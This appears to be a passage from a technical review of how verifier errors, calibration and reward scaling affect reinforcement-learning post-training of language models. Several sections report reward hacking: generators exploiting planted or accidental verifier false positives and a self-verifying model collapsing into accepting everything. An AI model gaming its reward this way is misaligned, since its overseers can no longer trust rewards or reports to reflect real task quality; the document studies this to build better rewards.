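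Small differences between wrong answers aren't always noise, though. One attempt may go wrong in the first line and another in the last, and a verifier that can tell them apart gives the generator something to learn from when every answer fails. Agnihotri and Kapoor used their verifier to find the first wrong step in each of 800 failed solutions, then had the generator try again from that point. It succeeded 13.3% of the time when restarted just before the step and 6.9% when restarted just after it. When the step was chosen at random, restarting before or after it made no difference. So the verifier's estimate of how far a solution got before going wrong was informative.

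Adding verifier scores to the reward made little difference to accuracy in one experiment. It compared two training runs on the 1,758 hardest problems, one that used only the answer key and one that also gave failed attempts up to half a point for progress. In the second run, between 42% and 51% of groups contained no correct answer, so the generator would have learned nothing from them with the answer key alone. Even so, accuracy on MATH500 was 75.7% with the extra credit and 75.3% without it, a difference well within the noise.

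### Where the scale still matters

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the generator close to the model it started from. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions are apart. If training maximises the mean reward minus this penalty, the best possible generator has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model. The odds between two answers to the same prompt are therefore multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). With β = 0.1, a value that *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and a gap of 0.1 by 2.7.

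Recalibration can cause such a change. Temperature scaling with T = 2 turns scores of 0.7 and 0.5 into 0.6 and 0.5, which halves the gap. If a developer recalibrates a reward without adjusting β, the generator may learn less even though the scores are more accurate. Verifier B's gap of 0.01 would multiply the odds by only 1.1.

These figures apply when the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. Under standard GRPO, the normalised advantages replace the rewards in the objective, so rescaling the scores on a prompt still cancels out. The penalty then offers little protection against noise, because GRPO enlarges the gap between two wrong answers from 0.02 to 2.83 before it is weighed against β. Some training runs also use little or no penalty. Agnihotri and Kapoor set β to 0.001, and one experiment discussed below omits the penalty.

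Scale also matters when developers add a verifier score to other rewards. Kwok and colleagues standardised their verifier's preferences within each group of 16 answers and added them, with a weight of 0.1, to a reward for correctness and format. Two standardised scores in a group of 16 can differ by at most 5.7, so the verifier can shift the difference between two answers' rewards by at most 0.57. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer in the same format can't receive a higher total reward.

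That safeguard can fail when all 16 answers are wrong and equally well formatted, because the verifier's term is then the only part of the reward that varies. If GRPO divides the total reward by its standard deviation, the weight of 0.1 cancels, and the verifier's scores have the same effect as they would at full weight.

### Raw scores or accept and reject

A developer can also use a threshold to turn scores into rewards of 0 and 1. This removes the noise among answers that score 0.01 to 0.03, but it also removes real differences. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, Tim's two 34s and the 42 all get a reward of 1.

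An example illustrates the drawback of using a threshold. Half of the answers to a problem are correct, and the scores are calibrated on this problem. A quarter of the answers score 0.9, half score 0.5 and a quarter score 0.1.

| Reward | Mean for correct answers | Mean for wrong answers | Gap | Standard deviation | Gap after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
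| Calibrated score | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| 1 if the score is above 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The thresholded reward separates correct from wrong answers by more without the division, but the calibrated score does better with it. The second result isn't specific to this example. The last column is proportional to the correlation between the reward and correctness, and the function of a score that correlates best with correctness is the success rate at each score, which is what a score calibrated on the problem equals. This is an argument for calibrated rewards under GRPO, but it requires calibration on each problem, and any shifted or rescaled version of the calibrated score does equally well.

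The shape of the reward can greatly affect training results. Yu and colleagues compared two rewards computed from the probabilities of a reference answer's tokens: their mean and their product, which is the likelihood of the whole sequence. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 barely changes the mean but multiplies the product by five. Training on the mean gave 55.4% on TheoremQA, and training on the product gave 33.5%. The two rewards can also rank answers differently, so the 22-point difference isn't purely an effect of scale.

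*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a reward that gives a bonus to responses that pass a rule-based check and score above the judge's mean score. Squaring all the scores could change which responses get the bonus, because the mean of the squared scores generally differs from the square of the mean. Using the median as the threshold would avoid this, apart from ties.

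### Random errors and the factor J

For a verifier that accepts or rejects, a short calculation shows what its errors do to training. Let T again be the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. A correct answer has an expected reward of T and a wrong one of F. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

expected reward = F + (T − F) × Y.

Subtracting the group mean removes F, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers. This leaves the true reward multiplied by Youden's index, J = T − F, where T is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. In Dr. GRPO, the expected update is J times the update a perfect verifier would give.

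Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which depends on both error rates and on the base rate b. The table shows the expected difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer, using the error rates of the two verifiers from the discussion of best-of-n at large n.

| Verifier | T | F | J | Difference at b = 0.1 | Difference at b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
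| Language model | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 2.18 | 1.18 |

On hard problems, AceMath gives twice as much signal as the language model, because the language model's many false positives add variance. On easy problems, the two are about equal. The added variance may be why false positives lowered accuracy more than false negatives did in one of Rad and colleagues' experiments, reported in Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies. With J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

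Rad and colleagues use J to predict the course of training when the verifier's errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. In their model, if J is above zero, the generator's accuracy rises towards 100% on every prompt that it sometimes solves. If J is zero, accuracy drifts, and if J is below zero, it falls towards zero. Noise that doesn't change the sign of J affects how fast accuracy changes but not where it ends up. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificially flipped test results. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

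El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise also lowers the final accuracy. The two results differ because Rad and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of their basic model. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, β is 0.1 and there is no division. A perfect verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000, which gives an accuracy of 99.6%. With J = 0.5, the factor is exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, and the accuracy settles at 60% however long training continues.

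Real training runs can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flipped rewards on 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4. The three-regime model doesn't explain this collapse.

### Correcting for known error rates

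If T and F are known, there is an obvious correction. Replace each reward r with

(r − F) / (T − F),

which has an expected value of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that this achieves nothing under standard GRPO. The correction is a shift and a positive rescaling, and the normalisation removes both. A correction has to survive the division, so they replace the standard deviation of the observed rewards with an estimate of what it would be without errors. Alternatively, they use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide.

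The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after Dr. GRPO training, with each reward model's scores thresholded into accept or reject.

| Generator | Reward model | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5 | 59.2 |

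The gains are consistent but hard to interpret. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all prompts, and in Dr. GRPO the shift by F cancels, so the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. A higher learning rate with a weaker KL penalty would have exactly the same effect. The experiments may mostly show that the original settings were too cautious for a noisy reward. That would still be useful, but a developer could find better settings by tuning, without estimating any error rates.

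Some of the differences may also be noise. El Mansouri and colleagues tried the obvious correction under standard GRPO, where by their own argument it should change nothing. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They read the drop as confirmation that the correction needs both parts, but a drop where they predicted no change suggests that results can vary by a few points between runs.

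El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates on wrong answers made by altering numbers in correct ones, so AceMath's false positive rate on the generator's own mistakes may be higher than the estimated 2%.

### Errors that point somewhere

The errors discussed so far are random. Errors that depend on something the generator can change, such as the style or opening words of its output, are a harder problem.

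With a perfect reward, the expected update is the average of Y × ∇log π(y). With a verifier score S in place of Y, the update is off by the average of

(S − Y) × ∇log π(y).

The gradient ∇log π(y), which points in the direction that makes answer y more likely, averages to zero over the generator's own answers to a prompt. The expression is therefore the covariance between this gradient and the verifier's error. A constant error adds nothing to the covariance, but an error that is larger for one kind of answer shifts the generator towards that kind.

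Calibration doesn't prevent this. Suppose a generator answers one problem 200 times, 100 times in a plain style and 100 times in a polished one, and the verifier uses two scores.

| | Plain | Polished | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scored 0.8 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Of those, correct | 40 | 56 | 96 (80%) |
| Answers scored 0.3 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Of those, correct | 24 | 0 | 24 (30%) |
| Mean score | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
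| Accuracy | 64% | 56% | 60% |

The verifier is perfectly calibrated on this problem, and its scores carry information about which answers are correct. But polished answers score 0.20 higher on average and are correct less often, so if style is the easiest thing for training to change, training will make the generator's answers more polished and less accurate. Once every answer is polished, the mean score is 0.70 and the accuracy is 56%, so the same verifier is now overconfident.

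Removing this bias requires the verifier's mean error to be the same for both styles, but not necessarily zero. A miscalibrated verifier can therefore meet this condition, and one that is calibrated overall can still fail to. Calibration within each style would be enough, but a developer can only check the styles they have thought of, and the generator may produce others.

An error can also be too rare to show up in any test. Suppose half of a generator's answers to a problem are correct and the verifier scores nearly all of them 0.5, but one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that makes it wrong and raises its score to 1. The ECE is about 0.001. With β = 0.05 and no division, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of that phrase by exp(0.5/0.05), about 22,000, so 96% of answers end up containing it.

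Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study where a developer in this situation should collect labels for recalibration in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Labelling the starting model's typical answers is a poor choice, because few or none of them will contain the phrase. In a simplified model with many rare bad answers, they prove that this approach can require more labels, roughly in proportion to how rare the bad answers are. They propose sampling from a model already trained against the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on its less likely outputs, then recalibrating the judge and training again from the original model.

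The guarantee assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's score, which developers usually can't check. In experiments with clinical notes and a controlled test of sycophancy, recalibrating on these samples reduced reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better), but recalibrating on the starting model's samples did not.

### False positives that generators exploit

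Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of verifier error matters more than its frequency. The clearest evidence comes from a study that planted false positives in arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. When it favored answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the generator didn't exploit it.

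The damage depended on how much the trigger increased the reward and how often the generator produced it at the start of training, because a generator that never writes the trigger can't learn that it increases the reward.

Such errors also occur without being deliberately introduced. One language-model judge in the survey tended to accept responses that only opened like reasoning, and after training against it, 94% of the generator's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Another judge accepted empty responses often enough that training collapsed in five of ten runs. Training a small model with a PRM's score as the outcome reward cut its GSM8K accuracy from 71% to 31%.

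Errors that a generator can't exploit do much less harm. In another study, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The number of false positives didn't grow over 800 training steps.

Even without exploitation, J can fall as the generator improves. In the earlier example based on Zhou and colleagues' measurements, changing the generator from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B lowers a verifier's J from 0.63 to 0.12. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have not yet directly measured how much J falls as a single generator improves during training.

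In Agnihotri and Kapoor's logs, the gap between the mean score and the accuracy barely moved over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, and there was no sign of exploitation. This is only a partial check, because 100 steps is short. In the survey, reward and true performance began to diverge at about step 250 for one generator and about step 450 for another.

### A more accurate verifier is not always a better reward

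Two results in the survey show that a verifier's accuracy only loosely predicts its value in training. xVerify, a model that compares answers with a reference, is far more accurate than the rule-based program Math-Verify, but using it as the reward instead improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. The gain may have been small because a rule-based checker's errors are mostly false negatives, which slow learning without reinforcing wrong answers. Many groups of answers are also entirely correct or entirely wrong (57% in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment), and even a perfect checker provides no training signal on those.

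The second result comes from training without reference answers, where the generator's own majority answer serves as the label. One study gave more weight in the vote to answers that a verifier accepted. This beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, even though only 25% to 39% of the accepted answers were correct. Using the same verifier as a filter, so that every rejected answer was discarded, made training worse.

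A verifier with 30% precision can still be useful. If only 10% of answers are correct to begin with, an accepted answer is three times as likely to be correct as one picked at random. A weighted vote can give accepted answers more weight while still letting the other samples outvote them. A filter removes rejected answers entirely, which may leave only a few votes, most of them wrong.

### Checklists and self-verification

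Many tasks have several requirements, and a response can meet only some of them. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A verifier answers each question separately, and the reward is the share of items it marks as satisfied. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of the three earns 0.67. This "soft" reward gives partial credit and isn't an estimate of the probability that the whole response is correct.

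Splitting the judgment into K items reduces noise. If the errors on the items are independent, the variance of their average is at most 1/(4K), compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict. The drawback is that splitting also rewards incomplete responses. Dash and colleagues measured the verifiers' error rates against exact rules.

| Verifier | J, whole response | J, single item | IFEval after training on whole-response verdicts | IFEval after training on checklists |
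|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.14 | 0.59 | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.26 | 0.57 | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The generator, Command R7B, scored 73.9% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval before training and 88.9% after training with the exact rules as the reward. The checklist helped only with the weaker verifier. The J values for whole responses look too low to explain such large gains. Dash and colleagues suggest that the verifiers sometimes rejected a response for its content when the rules checked only its format, which counts as an error in the table but may still be a reasonable training signal.

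A single item's J also overstates how well a checklist separates a complete response from one that misses one item. With six items and the 20B model's error rates, the expected reward is 0.87 for a response that satisfies all six and 0.77 for one that satisfies five. This gap of J/6, or about 0.10, is smaller than the random variation in either reward. The checklist separates responses most reliably when they differ in several items.

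Dash and colleagues then used one set of parameters to both generate and verify responses. A shared model can raise its reward by writing better responses or by verifying more leniently, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the measured reward improved. They call this "always-yes collapse". A verifier that accepts everything has T = F = 1, so J is zero and its rewards contain no information about quality.

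Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse in runs of 100 steps by combining three measures. They kept training the model to verify labelled examples and recent responses, averaged several verdicts per item, and penalised "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0%, a gain of about three points. Training with a separate verifier gained ten points or more, though in longer runs. But using the original model, kept fixed, as the separate verifier produced no gain, so a weak verifier limited training even when it couldn't become more lenient.

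### Comparing calibrated and uncalibrated rewards

Very few experiments directly compare calibrated with uncalibrated rewards. *SCRIBE* (2026) adjusts a judge's scores before training, using a table of the success rate for each score and type of subgoal. But using calibrated rewards isn't by itself evidence that calibration helps.

Yu and colleagues use a correction they call debiasing. They subtract the probability the generator gives the reference answer without any reasoning, then clip the result to lie between 0 and 1. Performance fell by 2.4 to 2.7 points without this correction. But the amount they subtract is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels wherever training subtracts the group mean. Any benefit under GRPO would have to come from the clipping, or from its effect on which prompts the filter drops.

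Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment comes closest to a direct test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Dr. GRPO for 100 steps, varying only the reward. Two of the rewards come from the same 27-billion-parameter base model. One is the score from their verifier, which has a specially trained output layer, and the other is based on the base model's ordinary token probabilities.

| Reward | ECE during training | AUC during training | MATH500 accuracy |
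|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | | | 72.2% |
| Random | | | 72.8% |
| Token probabilities | 0.141 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Their verifier | 0.074 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | | | 76.9% |

Their verifier did as well as the answer key, and the random reward shows that the gain didn't come from training alone. The two verifiers differ by 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1), and each result comes from a single run. Agnihotri and Kapoor call this comparison unresolved.

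Even a clear win for the better-calibrated verifier wouldn't have shown that calibration was the cause, because that verifier also ranked answers better. In groups of eight with one correct answer, it put that answer first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the token probabilities. Both rewards had also been through Platt scaling, so the comparison included no uncalibrated reward. Much of the remaining difference in ECE arose because token probabilities were too low by about 0.11 on average and the other scores by only about 0.05. Any part of that error that is constant within a prompt cancels in Dr. GRPO.

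To isolate the effect of calibration, a developer would have to do two training runs with the same verifier and, in the second, pass its scores through an increasing, nonlinear function that makes the ECE much worse but preserves the ranking. The developer would have to tune the learning rate and KL penalty separately for each run, and repeat both runs enough times to detect a difference of about a point.
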